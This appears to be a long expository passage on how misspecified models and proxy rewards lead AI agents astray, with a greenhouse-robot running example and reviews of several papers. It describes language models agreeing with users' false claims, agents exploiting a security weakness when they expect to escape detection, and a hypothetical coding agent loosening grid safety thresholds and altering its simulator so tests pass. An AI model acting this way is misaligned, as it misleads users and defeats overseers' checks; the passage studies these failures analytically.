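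*LHAW* found similar cases by running agents on the shortened instructions. It calls a deletion benign if every attempt still reaches the same successful result, divergent if the results vary but some succeed, and outcome-critical if every attempt fails. Of 233 shortened versions of office tasks, 15 were benign, 54 were divergent, 146 were outcome-critical, and 18 had become different, valid tasks. The method favoured deleting pieces that a language model had rated as critical and hard to guess, so the small number of benign cases doesn't show that harmless omissions are rare.

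Adding a true claim to a specification can also do harm. Suppose the greenhouse designer writes only that θ is below 0.8, and the robot treats the remaining values as equally likely. Its average for θ is 0.4, so it correctly waits on the first morning. If the designer adds that θ is above 0.4, which is also true, the average rises to 0.6 and the robot waters, for an expected loss of 0.1. The new claim ruled out the low values that had kept the average down. Dennis acknowledges that underspecification error doesn't always fall as a specification grows.

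### When a wrong number is cheap

False claims also differ in how much damage they do. Dennis compares two games in which an agent bets on a hidden bit. In "guess the bit", a right guess earns 1 and a wrong guess earns 0. "Pay to guess the bit" adds a safe option that earns nearly as much as a right guess, whatever the bit is. If the safe option earns 0.9, the agent should guess only when it is more than 90% sure of the bit.

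The difference is visible on a graph where each strategy is a point, with its average payoff when the bit is 0 on one axis and its average payoff when the bit is 1 on the other. The best available trade-offs form a line called the Pareto frontier. In the first game, this line runs straight from (1, 0) to (0, 1). In the second, the safe option adds a corner at (0.9, 0.9). The agent chooses the point where a ruler, tilted according to its belief about the bit and slid outward, last touches the frontier. When the ruler is almost parallel to the straight line, a slight change of tilt can move the point of contact from one end to the other. At the corner, the ruler can tilt a long way and still touch the same point, so a designer can write any probability between 10% and 90% in the second game without changing what the agent does.

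Dennis concludes that misspecification error is high where the frontier is nearly straight, and says that small errors in the first game can "dramatically reduce performance". His own formula gives a smaller effect. Suppose the bit is 1 with probability 0.51 and the designer writes 0.49. The agent then guesses 0 instead of 1 and is right 49% of the time instead of 51%, a loss of 0.02. The loss is small because the two guesses are almost equally good.

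The corner protects the designer only from small errors, and large ones can even reverse the comparison. If the true probability is 0.5 and the designer writes 0.95, the agent in the first game loses nothing, because either guess is right half the time. The agent in the second game gives up a guaranteed 0.9 for a guess worth 0.5 on average.

Watering is the greenhouse's safe option, since it costs 1 whether or not the soil is dry. The true value of θ, 0.45, is close to the switching point of 0.5. If the designer overestimates θ by slightly more than 0.05, the robot waters by mistake, but this adds only 0.1 to the cost each morning. If θ were 0.1, the designer would have to overestimate it by more than 0.4 to cause the same mistake, which would add 0.8 each morning.

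### How much to specify

If false claims can do harm and omissions are sometimes harmless, a designer may do best to stop before specifying everything. Dennis shows this with many separate copies of the second game, each with its own payoffs. The designer can write down the probability for any number of the bits, and the agent treats the rest as fifty-fifty. The designer knows the true probabilities but writes each one down with a random error of variance 1/4, cut off at 0 and 1.

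The designer starts with the bits that are most worth specifying. These are nearly certain, with a large prize for a right guess and a poor safe option, so a correct claim helps a lot and a moderate error does no harm. The last bits to be specified are close to fifty-fifty and have a good safe option. The agent already handles these correctly by default, and a wrong probability could make it guess. Underspecification error therefore falls quickly at first and then levels off, while misspecification error keeps rising. Their sum is lowest when the designer specifies some of the bits but not all. Dennis likens this to the bias-variance trade-off in statistics, in which a model can have too many adjustable parameters as well as too few.

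A smaller invented case has only two bits, with a right guess worth 10 and the safe option worth 6. The first bit is 1 with probability 0.95, and the second with probability 0.5. The designer's probabilities are always 0.2 too high or too low, capped at 1. If the designer makes no claims, the agent takes the safe option twice and gets 12. If the designer specifies the first bit, as either 0.75 or 1, the agent guesses it and the expected total rises to 15.5. If the designer also specifies the second, as 0.3 or 0.7, the agent guesses that too and the expected total falls to 14.5, so the best specification makes a claim about only the first bit.

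This argument requires the games to be separate and the designer to know which claims are most valuable, which depends on the true probabilities. When claims are useful only in combination, as in the test that rewards only two right answers, the first may add little value and the second a lot. Dennis says the two errors don't always move steadily in one direction, so the total may have more than one low point. The best length also depends on how careful the designer is, and this designer is very careless. With a variance of 1/4, the designer writes down a true probability of 0.5 as 0 or 1 about a third of the time.

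Instructions for language models can have a best length even if the designer makes no mistakes. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) drew up 60 requirements for three tasks: explaining code, giving travel advice and describing products. They wrote prompts that stated different subsets of the requirements and checked the models' output against all of them. In 41.1% of cases, the models met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time, so stating it could improve the output very little. The figure was 70.7% for requirements about format but 22.9% for conditional ones, such as warning travellers about bad weather.

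As the prompts grew from one requirement to 19, accuracy on the stated requirements fell by as much as 19%. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the models' limited ability to follow many instructions at once and to conflicts between requirements. It can happen even when everything in the prompt is true. In the framework's terms, the fault is in opt, which Dennis assumes can solve any problem it receives. Yang and colleagues raised accuracy by 4.8% on average with methods that optimised how to word the requirements or which ones to state. Choosing which ones to state could also shorten the prompts by 43%. They tested models from 2024 and early 2025, and newer models may handle longer lists.

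### What the framework takes for granted

Dennis acknowledges that focusing on the designer's interests is a simplification and that, to help the analysis, he also assumes specifications have clear meanings. The total specification error doesn't depend on this second assumption, but splitting the error does, because someone has to decide which feature each claim is about.

The greenhouse claim shows how much can depend on that decision. "θ is 0.2 or 0.6" could answer the question of which values θ can take, as it did above, or the question of whether θ is one of those two numbers. On the second reading, the corrected answer is only "no", which leaves the robot about as uncertain as "θ is between 0 and 1" does. The robot's early mistakes then count as underspecification error, although the designer's words and the robot's behaviour have not changed. Misspecification error can even be negative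 on this reading, because on the second morning the robot with the false claim still waits, while the robot with the corrected claim waters if the first night was dry.

An instruction in ordinary language leaves much more room for interpretation. The framework also holds opt fixed, but companies regularly replace the language models they supply. When Yang and colleagues compared successive versions of the same models, performance fell by more than 20% on 5.9% of the unstated requirements, almost twice the share for stated ones. After one update, GPT-4o was 48% less likely to produce text that was easy to skim. An omission that was harmless under the old model can therefore become harmful even if the designer doesn't change the instruction.

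The definition assumes that the designer knows the true distribution, and Dennis doesn't defend this assumption at length. It suits a designer who knows the facts and has to decide which to write down. He suggests extending the framework to designers who are unsure which claims are valuable and could ask the agent, which may understand better how to solve the problem. That would help a designer who knows that θ is 0.45 but not whether it matters.

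The greenhouse designer doesn't know θ. If they calculated the specification error from their own beliefs, they would get zero instead of 0.1 a morning, because the specification would match those beliefs exactly.

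## When the model of the environment is wrong

The greenhouse robot can never learn that θ is 0.45, because its prior allows only 0.2 and 0.6. As it takes more readings, it settles on 0.6 and stops choosing the right action.

### Learning when every hypothesis is false

What the robot comes to believe depends on KL divergence, which measures how badly one probability distribution predicts data from another. For each possible reading, divide its true probability by the probability that the candidate gives it, and take the logarithm. The KL divergence is the average of these logarithms, weighted by the true probabilities. For a candidate value q in the greenhouse, it is

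D(q) = 0.45 × ln(0.45 ÷ q) + 0.55 × ln(0.55 ÷ (1 − q))

This is zero if q is 0.45 and positive otherwise. It is about 0.159 for q = 0.2 and 0.046 for q = 0.6, so 0.6 is the better of the two wrong predictions.

Berk proved in 1966 that a Bayesian learner's belief eventually concentrates on the hypotheses with the smallest KL divergence from the truth, even if none of them is correct. Jin (2026), in *Singular Equilibrium and Selection of Narratives*, states the theorem for data drawn from a fixed distribution that the learner's actions don't affect. The greenhouse readings meet this condition because the sensor reports every day and the robot's choice doesn't affect the next night.

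Suppose that 45 of the first 100 nights are dry. Each dry night triples the odds in favour of 0.6 and each moist night halves them, so odds that start even reach about 80,000 to 1. These data make the robot almost certain of 0.6, so it wrongly waters every morning, whereas with no data it rightly waited.

The candidate that the robot abandoned, 0.2, would have led to the right action. It is a worse forecast than 0.6, but it lies on the correct side of 0.5, which KL divergence does not measure. By the same formula, the belief settles on 0.6 whenever the true value is above about 0.387, but watering is worthwhile only above 0.5. The two-value model therefore does lasting harm only if the true value lies between 0.387 and 0.5. If the true value were 0.3, the model would still exclude it, but the robot would settle on 0.2 and correctly wait.

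The robot's near certainty is no evidence that its model is right, because Bayes' rule compares the candidates only with each other. The odds in favor of 0.6 keep rising as long as it predicts better than 0.2, even if both predict badly. A robot that is sure of 0.6 should expect 60 dry nights in 100, so separately comparing that forecast with the 45 it saw would expose the problem.

Extra information can also do harm when an agent is wrong about where it came from. *2-Step Agent* (Nyberg, Tugnoli and colleagues, 2026) describes a clinician who sees a statistical prediction that a cancer patient has two months to live. Heavy treatment may still help this patient if the patients in the training data received minimal treatment, but palliative care is better if they received the heaviest treatment. Nyberg and colleagues simulated a simpler version of this problem, with a decision-maker who updates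 by Bayes' rule and reasons correctly about cause and effect. Even then, a single misaligned prior belief could make outcomes worse with the prediction than without it.

### When actions determine the data

Berk's theorem doesn't cover agents whose actions affect what they observe. Suppose again that the greenhouse sensor works only on mornings when the robot waits, but that the robot considers only that morning's expected loss. If the first two nights are dry, it waters and gets no reading, so its belief doesn't change and it keeps watering forever. This can happen even if θ is really 0.2, when the expected loss each morning is 0.4 for waiting and 1 for watering. The first two nights are both dry only 4% of the time, but later dry nights can also lead the robot to start watering, and about 18% of such robots end up watering permanently.

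These robots have a correct model, because 0.2 is one of their candidates. They fail because they stop experimenting. A robot that valued future readings would wait longer before it gave up, though it could still be unlucky. Misspecification makes the outcome much worse. If θ is 0.45, the readings favour 0.6 on average, and all these robots eventually start watering and never stop.

In 2016 the economists Esponda and Pouzo introduced the Berk-Nash equilibrium, which describes where such a process can settle. A pattern of behaviour is a Berk-Nash equilibrium if it is optimal given some belief, and that belief assigns probability only to the hypotheses with the smallest KL divergence from the truth, measured on the data the behaviour produces. In the greenhouse with the part-time sensor, the equilibria depend on the true value of θ as follows.

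| True θ | Always wait | Always water |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | Equilibrium: the readings fit 0.2 best, so waiting looks better | Equilibrium: there are no readings, so nothing contradicts a belief in 0.6 |
| 0.45 | Not an equilibrium: the readings fit 0.6 best, so watering looks better | Equilibrium: there are no readings, so nothing contradicts a belief in 0.6 |

An agent can hold any belief about an action it never tries, because every hypothesis fits equally well when there is no data. The definition therefore covers agents that fail to experiment as well as agents with false models.

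### Actions with lasting effects

The 2016 version assumes that the agent faces the same problem each time. Esponda and Pouzo (2021), in *Equilibrium in misspecified Markov decision processes*, extend it to environments in which an action also changes the situation the agent faces next. Their agent knows the possible states, the possible actions and the payoffs, but is uncertain about the transition probabilities, and the true ones may not be among those it considers. In one of their examples, an agent working on a task that takes effort doesn't realise that today's performance depends partly on yesterday's.

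An equilibrium is now a set of long-run frequencies, one for each combination of state and action. The two conditions on behaviour and belief still apply, with the KL divergence averaged over the combinations and weighted by their frequencies. The third condition is that if the agent acts this way and the environment follows its true transition probabilities, each state must keep occurring as often as before.

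A variation on the greenhouse has the same flaw as the effort example. Suppose watering has an after-effect, so the soil dries on 30% of nights after the robot waters and on 60% of nights after it waits. The sensor again reports every day. The robot can represent any θ between 0 and 1 but assumes that θ is the same every night. Its best plan would be to water on alternate days, for an average loss of 0.8, compared with 1 for always watering and 1.2 for always waiting.

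The robot can't keep to the best plan. If it alternated, it would see dry soil on 45% of mornings, conclude that θ is 0.45, and stop watering. It would then see dry soil 60% of the time and start again. In equilibrium it waters on a third of mornings, which makes the soil dry exactly half the time and leaves the robot indifferent between watering and waiting. Even if it never waters twice in a row, its average loss is then about 0.93. The robot's estimate of the average is accurate, but its model can't represent the after-effect of watering, so it can't see that waiting has a low expected loss on the day after a watering.

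Esponda and Pouzo prove that at least one equilibrium exists under fairly mild conditions. They don't prove that a learning agent will reach one, only that if its behaviour settles down, it settles on an equilibrium. Even this requires one of the following to be true:

- the agent believes, rightly or wrongly, that the present state has no effect on the next one
- the data would lead it to a single belief whatever actions it took
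- every state continues to occur

The greenhouse robot meets the first condition because it ignores the after-effect. Esponda and Pouzo give an example where none of the three conditions holds and a steady state isn't an equilibrium, even though the agent's model is correct. An agent that faces the same problem every time never expects to be worse off for learning something. But when states change too, an action that teaches the agent something may also leave it in a worse position, so it may avoid that action for reasons a fixed belief doesn't capture.

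### Beliefs that never settle

An agent's behaviour may not settle. Nyarko showed in 1991 that a monopolist with a false model of demand can cycle between prices forever. *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification* (Dai, Chen and Qian, 2026) works out when this happens to an agent that uses posterior sampling, also known as Thompson sampling. In each period, the agent picks one of its hypotheses at random, weighted by their current probabilities, and acts as if it were true. It therefore experiments while it is unsure, without having to plan its experiments.

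The analysis starts with two hypotheses and two actions. If the same action is best under both hypotheses, the agent always takes it. If a different action is best under each, the result depends on which hypothesis the data from each action tend to support.

| Regime | Data from an action tend to support | Long-run belief |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Self-confirming | The hypothesis that recommends it | Settles on one of the two, partly by luck |
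| Uniform dominance | The same hypothesis, whichever action it is | Settles on that hypothesis |
| Self-defeating | The rival hypothesis | Never settles |

Dai and colleagues apply this to a firm that is learning about demand while it sets prices. Invented figures show how the self-defeating case works. The firm believes each $1 increase in price reduces sales by 1, but the actual reduction is 1.5. It is unsure whether demand at a price of zero would be 12 or 8, but the true figure is 12.5. The price that looks best to the firm is $6 if it believes 12 and $4 if it believes 8.

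At $6, the two hypotheses predict 6 sales and 2 sales. The true average is 3.5, which is closer to 2, so the sales support the hypothesis under which $4 is the better price. At $4, the predictions are 8 and 4 and the true average is 6.5, so the sales support the hypothesis under which $6 is better. However much data the firm collects, it keeps switching between the two prices and, with these figures, charges each half the time. It earns an average of $26 a period at $4 and $21 at $6, so it loses $2.50 a period compared with always charging $4.

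Demand is fixed and the firm will never learn any more, but an outside observer who saw the price vary for years might conclude that demand was changing or that the firm was still learning. If the firm instead overestimated its customers' sensitivity to price, its belief would always settle, though possibly on the worse price.

Endless switching may be less common in agents with richer models. Dai and colleagues note that the same error about price sensitivity leads to a stable equilibrium if the firm can consider a continuous range of demand levels and always charges the price it believes is best. They also find that, under mild symmetry assumptions, the conditions under which the agent keeps considering every hypothesis become harder to meet as the number of hypotheses grows. Belief then usually settles on one hypothesis or keeps moving among a few.

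### Small errors and large samples

When an agent has a continuous range of hypotheses, many of them may fit the data equally well. Berk's theorem doesn't determine which of these the agent will believe, but Jin shows that Bayes' rule itself often does, for reasons unrelated to their truth.

In Jin's example, a worker tries to explain a disappointing career. She has two measures of her results, and both average zero. Her model represents her ability as q and her circumstances as c, each a number between 0 and 1. It predicts that the two measures average q(c − d) and q(q − c), where d is a fixed threshold. Two explanations fit perfectly. Either her ability is zero and her circumstances could be anything, or her ability and circumstances both equal d.

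After t observations, the values that still fit well are those within about 1/√t of a perfect fit. They form a strip around the first explanation, with an area that shrinks like 1/√t, and a disc around the second, with an area that shrinks like 1/t. The odds in favour of the first explanation therefore grow like √t, and the same holds for any smooth prior that gives some weight to every value. The worker ends up blaming her ability, although the other explanation fits her data just as well. Jin describes this as a form of Occam's razor, since the first explanation needs one coincidence and the second needs two. But the preference can reverse if the fit worsens slowly enough around the second explanation.

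Jin also reports that an arbitrarily small misspecification can change which explanation the agent comes to believe, probably because the effect of the error grows exponentially with the number of observations. If an error in the model makes one explanation fit better by δ per observation, it multiplies that explanation's odds by about e^(δt) after t observations. This factor eventually overtakes √t, however small δ is. With δ = 0.001, that takes roughly 4,000 observations, ignoring constant factors and chance.

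A designer therefore can't assume that a nearly correct model will lead to nearly correct beliefs. The explanations still make almost the same predictions about the data so far, so the error matters mainly when their predictions differ about actions the agent isn't taking. In a later version of Jin's example, the worker can pay to move to a new job that she thinks is less demanding. If she blames her ability, she stays, because she thinks she lacks the ability to gain anything from the move. The result has some relevance to neural networks, in which different internal settings commonly produce the same predictions. But it concerns Bayesian learners with unlimited data, which ordinary training only approximates.

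### Whether the truth can be included

Demski and Garrabrant (2019) argue in *Embedded Agency* that no agent in the real world can make its hypothesis space large enough to contain the complete truth, which would be the obvious remedy for a wrong model. They contrast two imaginary agents, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei is playing a video game, which he affects only through the controller and sees only on the screen. He can hold the whole game in his mind, along with every other game he might be playing. Emmy is part of the real world in which she acts, so she is smaller than it and can't store even one model of it that is accurate in every detail.

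The best-known theoretical agent of Alexei's kind is Hutter's AIXI, which assigns some probability to every environment a computer could simulate. Under some assumptions, it does reasonably well in all of them. But no computer can run AIXI, so its own hypotheses can't describe it. The guarantee depends on the agent being larger than its environment. Realizability fails for Emmy from the start, so the theorems that assume it don't apply to her. Demski and Garrabrant add that she will also have to change her mind in ways that Bayes' rule doesn't cover, as the greenhouse robot would if it started with only 0.2 and 0.6 and later thought of 0.45.

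This argument rules out a complete model of the world, but a task model doesn't have to be complete. "θ is between 0 and 1" contains the truth about the greenhouse because, by stipulation, the nights are independent and the soil dries with a fixed probability. In a real greenhouse, the soil would dry faster in hot weather, when the vents were open, and as the plants grew, so no fixed value of θ would be exactly right. A designer who added the weather to the model would still have left out the vents and the plants' growth.

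The objection therefore applies to almost any real task, but it doesn't show how much the designer loses. If a real bed dried on 45% of nights overall, for reasons the robot couldn't observe, a robot that could represent any θ would settle near 0.45 and wait, which is the best it could do with its readings. The robot with two candidate values would water forever. Both robots have false models, but only the first robot's best-fitting hypothesis recommends the right action.

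### Choosing which errors an agent can make

If every agent's model is wrong somewhere, a designer could try to choose errors that lead to safe behaviour. In *Epistemic Traps*, Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026) propose this for agents built on language models and call it subjective model engineering. They argue that safety depends on an agent's prior beliefs rather than being "a continuous function of reward magnitude".

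Xu and colleagues' main tool is Berk-Nash rationalizability, which Esponda and Pouzo introduced in 2025 to cover behaviour that never settles. The procedure starts with all the actions available to the agent. It removes every action that isn't optimal under any belief the agent could form from data produced by the remaining actions, and repeats this until there is nothing more to remove. The actions that are left are rationalizable. Esponda and Pouzo proved that, under suitable conditions on how the agent learns, any action it continues to take in the long run is rationalizable. Xu and colleagues define a system as safe if no unsafe action is rationalizable.

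They apply this to sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with users who are wrong. In their model, an agent can either agree with a user's mistake or correct it, and it receives approval or disapproval. Agreeing wins approval with probability p_S and correcting wins it with probability p_H. The agent doesn't treat these as separate numbers. It assumes that if agreeing wins approval with probability θ, correcting must win it with probability 1 − θ. If it agrees a fraction s of the time, its best-fitting value is

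θ = s × p_S + (1 − s) × (1 − p_H)

and it agrees if θ is above 0.5. Suppose correcting wins approval 90% of the time and agreeing wins it 70% of the time. An agent that always agrees learns that θ is 0.7, infers that correcting would win approval only 30% of the time, and carries on agreeing. An agent that always corrects learns that θ is 0.1 and carries on correcting. The two habits meet at s = 2/3: an agent that agrees more often than that will drift towards always agreeing.

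If both actions usually fail, the agent doesn't settle on either. Suppose users approve 20% of the time when it agrees (p_S) and 40% of the time when it corrects them (p_H). An agent that always agrees infers that correcting would succeed 80% of the time, so it switches. It then finds that correcting succeeds 40% of the time, infers that agreeing would succeed 60% of the time, and switches back. Correcting is the only rationalizable action if p_H is above 0.5 and p_S is below 0.5. An agent that knew both rates would correct users whenever p_H was higher than p_S.

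Xu and colleagues tested these predictions on six models: Qwen2.5-72B, Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini and GPT-5 Nano. In each round, a simulated user stated something false, such as that the earth is flat, and the model chose whether to agree or correct the user. It then scored 1 with the probability set for that action, and 0 otherwise. The researchers instructed the model to maximise a user satisfaction score and to learn from the record what earned rewards. Each run lasted 50 rounds, and the prompt included the ten most recent ones. They tried 100 combinations of p_S and p_H, with ten runs of each, and measured behaviour in the last fifth of each run.

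| p_S (agreeing) | p_H (correcting) | Prediction | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Below 0.5 | Above 0.5 | Corrects | Median rate of agreeing near zero |
| Above 0.5 | Below 0.5 | Agrees | Agreed nearly all the time |
| Above 0.5 | Above 0.5 | Either habit can last | Wide variation in how often models agreed |
| Below 0.5 | Below 0.5 | Keeps switching | Most frequent switching |

The results match the predictions well, and they count against the assumption that these models simply find the action with the higher reward. But they don't show that the models make the mistake that Xu and colleagues attribute to them. A learner would produce much the same four patterns without making that mistake if it tracked the two approval rates separately, remembered only its last ten rounds, expected 50% from an action it couldn't remember trying, and never experimented. It would tend to keep doing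 whatever it did first when both rates were above 50%, and keep going back to the action it had forgotten when both were below 50%. Xu and colleagues compare their prediction with an agent that already knows both rates, so the experiment can't separate these explanations.

The second experiment tests the claim about priors more directly. A model could report a security weakness for a certain reward of 10, or exploit it for 100 if it escaped detection and −100 if it didn't. With these payoffs, exploiting is worthwhile only if the chance of detection is below

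(100 − 10) ÷ (100 − (−100)) = 0.45

In theory, an agent that can't believe the detection risk is above 0.1 will exploit the weakness forever, however often it is caught, because its best-fitting belief is still 0.1. An agent that can't believe the risk is below 0.9 will never exploit it. If an agent's possible beliefs lie on both sides of 0.45, exploiting and not exploiting are both rationalizable.

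Xu and colleagues set up three such agents by giving the same six models different instructions, and they varied the true chance of detection from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. The overconfident agents exploited the weakness nearly every time, even when detection was certain, while the pessimistic agents almost never exploited it, even when detection was impossible. The agents with beliefs on both sides exploited it less often as the risk rose, but many still did when the chance of detection was above 0.45.

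The instructions largely determined this result. They described the overconfident agent as a hacker who thought the risk was below 10%, and included the line "you rarely update this belief, even after failures". The pessimistic agent's instructions put the risk above 90% and also made safety its highest priority, which is a goal and not a belief. The models' compliance over 50 rounds is evidence of how well they follow instructions, but it is little evidence about the beliefs they acquire in training or whether a designer could restrict those beliefs. Xu and colleagues suggest restricting them with separate risk-assessment modules, selected training data or changes to a model's internal circuits, but they tested none of these.

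The payoffs were the same throughout the experiment, so it does not show that the size of rewards is unimportant. In Xu and colleagues' formula, the payoffs set the threshold. If the penalty for being caught rose from 100 to 2,000, the threshold would fall from 0.45 to about 0.04. An agent that could believe in any risk up to 0.1 would then no longer be locked in, since being caught often enough would convince it to stop. In the sycophancy experiment, Xu and colleagues changed only the probability of reward, and behaviour changed with it. Their theory supports the narrower conclusion that no evidence will change what an agent does if all its possible beliefs lie on one side of the threshold. The designer then has to change either those possible beliefs or the payoffs.

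Restricting an agent to pessimistic beliefs also makes it miss rewards when the pessimism is wrong. That doesn't matter in the security game, where nobody wants the agent to exploit the weakness even if it would escape detection. In the greenhouse, a robot that could represent only values of θ above 0.5 would never leave a bed dry, but it would water every morning at a loss of 1, however many moist nights it observed.

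## When the goal is wrong, and treating it as evidence

A robot that can represent enough values of θ can correct a wrong one by reading its moisture sensor, but no soil reading will correct a wrong reward. Suppose again that the greenhouse designer's true loss from a dry bed is 3, not the 2 they wrote down, so that watering is right at θ = 0.45. A robot that knows θ is 0.45 but uses the written loss will wait every morning, because it calculates an average loss of 0.9 from waiting and 1 from watering. The designer's true average loss from waiting is 1.35.

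Researchers call the reward function that a designer gives an agent a proxy reward, to distinguish it from what the designer wants. When the proxy is wrong, improving the rest of the task model can do harm. The robot with two candidate values settles on θ = 0.6 and waters every morning, which happens to be right if a dry bed costs 3. Giving that robot the true value of θ, but not the true loss, would raise the designer's average loss from 1 to 1.35. (A corrupted reward signal is a different problem, and so is training that produces a wrong goal from a correct reward.)

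"Reward hacking" is the usual term for behaviour that scores well on a proxy but defeats the proxy's purpose. In one well-known case, an agent in a boat-racing game went round in circles collecting points instead of trying to win the race. Most known cases are about as harmless, and designers can usually patch the reward once they see the problem.

### How much information a safe goal needs

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask when a wrong proxy would lead to disaster. They study consequentialist rewards, which score only the outcome, not how the agent achieved it. A designer can use one to reward an agent for curing cancer without knowing how to cure it, but for the same reason can't foresee the agent's methods.

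In their illustration, a coding agent maintains the software for an energy grid and is rewarded for keeping outages low and passing simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which occur when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold, so the agent loosens the thresholds. It then alters the simulator so that its code still passes, leaving the grid at serious risk of a blackout. The designer could patch either fault after noticing it, but there are too many possible faults to list in advance.

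In the formal model, the true reward gives every outcome a value between −1 and 1. The designer writes the proxy first and never revises it. The agent then learns exactly how the environment works and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward.

Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe by comparison with two kinds of ignorance. An agent that chose its policy with no information about the environment or the designer's wishes would achieve little, good or bad. For example, a humanoid robot with an untrained network would fall over. They call the best expected result of such a policy the contemporary value. An agent that understood the environment but optimised a reward unrelated to the designer's wishes could do much worse, because it would rearrange the world to suit an arbitrary goal. They call the best expected result in this second case the primordial value. Performance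 is catastrophic if it falls below a threshold between the two values.

The main theorem sets a minimum for how much information about the true reward a safe proxy must contain:

information in bits ≥ (1 ÷ a) × KL(V†, V̄ + σ̄/2)

Here V† is the safety threshold, V̄ is the primordial value, and σ̄ is the standard deviation of the true reward when an agent optimises the best unrelated goal. The KL term is the KL divergence between two coins that land heads with those probabilities. The quantity a is the attainability of the most attainable outcome. An outcome's attainability is the highest probability with which an agent that knows the environment could bring it about, averaged over the possible environments.

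Marklund and colleagues explain the formula with a simplified case, which we illustrate here with invented numbers. Suppose 1% of outcomes are safe, with a reward of 1, and the rest have a reward of 0. The outcomes fall at random into 1,000 groups, and the environment makes only one group attainable. The designer doesn't know which group that will be, so the proxy has to rank a safe outcome first in many of them. For the agent to end up safe half the time, the proxy must contain an average of at least 2.3 bits about each group, or 2,300 bits altogether. Nearly all of this information will go unused, because it concerns groups the agent can't reach.

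### Which assumptions carry the conclusion

If attainability were one in a billion, the same calculation would give 2.3 billion bits, which is only about 290 megabytes. But if the information came from people choosing between pairs of outcomes, it would take at least 2.3 billion choices, because each choice supplies at most one bit.

Marklund and colleagues give a far larger figure. They say that specifying one outcome for the coding agent, such as a complete record of its future prompts, data and logs, might take terabytes, and that a contingency plan might need millions or billions of outcomes. But the formula counts the bits needed to pick out some safe outcome, not to write one out in full. If one outcome in a million is safe, picking one out takes about 20 bits, however long the records are. The number reaches terabytes only if almost every conceivable record is unsafe, perhaps because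 almost all of them are gibberish. In that case the safe records would have a lot in common, and a designer could describe them much more briefly than by listing them.

The theorem excludes such descriptions by assuming that the rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning the reward of one gives no information about the others. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and prove a second version that groups outcomes into cells. All outcomes in a cell have the same reward, and the rewards of different cells are still independent. The multiplier in the formula now depends on how often the agent can reach at least one outcome in a cell. Suppose a cell contains 1,000 outcomes, each attainable in one environment in a thousand, independently of the others. The agent can then reach at least one of them in about 63% of environments, so the multiplier drops from 1,000 to about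 1.6.

They doubt that generalisation would help this much, because similar outcomes tend to be attainable in the same environments. In the extreme case that they analyse, either every outcome in a cell is attainable or none is, so the cell is no easier to reach than a single outcome. That assumption is plausible for two records that differ by a few characters, but much less so for a category like "the grid keeps running", which covers a huge variety of records, at least one of which is nearly always attainable. The conclusion that a safe goal needs a prohibitive amount of information therefore depends mainly on how broadly an agent can generalise about what people want, which the theorem doesn't determine.

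Another assumption is that the designer's preferences are independent of which outcomes are attainable. But in a later paper, *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund and colleagues note that people want oxygen and live on a planet that has it, because they evolved there. If people's preferences have adapted to what their environment offers, they aren't independent of what is attainable.

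The later paper also replaces the way of defining catastrophe. It calls a reference value based on optimising an unrelated goal "problematic", because it relies on facts about what such an agent would achieve, and these are not obvious. The new definition needs no such agent. The baseline value is what the designer would get if nobody deployed the agent. The orthogonal value is what they would get from a sequence of states that has no connection with their preferences and that the shortest possible program could generate. In the computer game Minecraft, for example, a very short program could fill the world with random blocks or with nothing but air, and neither world would contain the city that a player had spent months building. Performance V is η-catastrophic, for a number η between 0 and 1, if

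V ≤ η × orthogonal value + (1 − η) × baseline value

Marklund and colleagues calculate the baseline and orthogonal values for a grid of 48 by 48 squares. One randomly placed square is the best place to be, and another is the worst. Human activity has already brought the world near the best square and, without an AI, would tend to bring it nearer. The baseline value is about 7.8, of which about 4.1 comes from the present position and 3.7 from expected progress. The orthogonal value is 0, because a sequence unrelated to the designer's preferences is as likely to be near the worst square as near the best.

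The example illustrates the definition but does not test the danger, because it contains no AI agent and the gap follows from the assumption that people have been improving things. An agent that destroyed nothing but froze the world in its present position would score 4.1, which is 0.47-catastrophic. The measure therefore counts progress that people would have made as well as benefits they already have.

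The unrelated goals in these definitions are an extreme case, since a designer would try to write a nearly correct proxy. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) shows that even such a proxy can lead to the worst possible outcome. In its example, an agent sets two switches at a railway junction. People value the four possible settings at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, where 0 is a crash. The agent agrees about the first three but values the crash at 1, so a powerful enough agent will cause it. In general, if people consider no state perfect, a proxy that is wrong about a single state can be catastrophic. With 20 switches there are over a million settings, so the agent could agree with people about 99.9999% of them and still choose a crash.

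This result shows what is possible, not how likely it is. If the error in the railway example fell on a random setting and gave it a random value between 0 and 1, the agent would rank the crash highest only 2.5% of the time. But training doesn't make errors at random, and Cross and colleagues don't estimate how often it would produce the dangerous kind. They also report a related dispute. In 2020, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell used a model to show when every proxy that leaves out one thing people value is catastrophic. Neth objected in 2026 that a proxy could include everything people value in a simplified form. Cross and colleagues find a condition under which some proxies of this kind are catastrophic too.

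### Limiting how hard the agent optimises

Since the danger comes from the agent's competence, one response is to limit that competence. Marklund and colleagues analyse an agent that starts with equal probability on each policy that looks best without any information, then shifts towards those with a higher proxy reward. It incurs a penalty for moving away from the starting distribution, measured by KL divergence. Each policy's probability is then proportional to e^(λ × proxy reward), where λ is the optimisation pressure.

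In an invented example, an agent has 1,000 policies to choose from. For 999 of them, the proxy reward equals the true value, and these values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The last policy exploits a loophole that gives it a proxy reward of 10, but its true value is −1.

| Optimisation pressure λ | Probability of using the loophole | Average true value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.50 |
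| 0.2 | 0.7% | 0.51 |
| 0.5 | 10% | 0.38 |
| 1 | 93% | −0.89 |

A little pressure helps, because the proxy is informative about ordinary policies, but more pressure leads the agent to exploit the loophole. Marklund and colleagues call this Goldilocks' Law. They prove that some proxy and some level of pressure will beat the contemporary value however few bits the designer can supply, provided that the policies that look equally good in advance sometimes turn out to differ. The theorem doesn't give the size of the improvement or a way to find the right pressure. In the table, the best setting gains less than 0.01, and a designer who didn't know about the loophole couldn't work out where to stop. Developers limit pressure in roughly this way when they keep a language model close to its pretrained version or stop training early.

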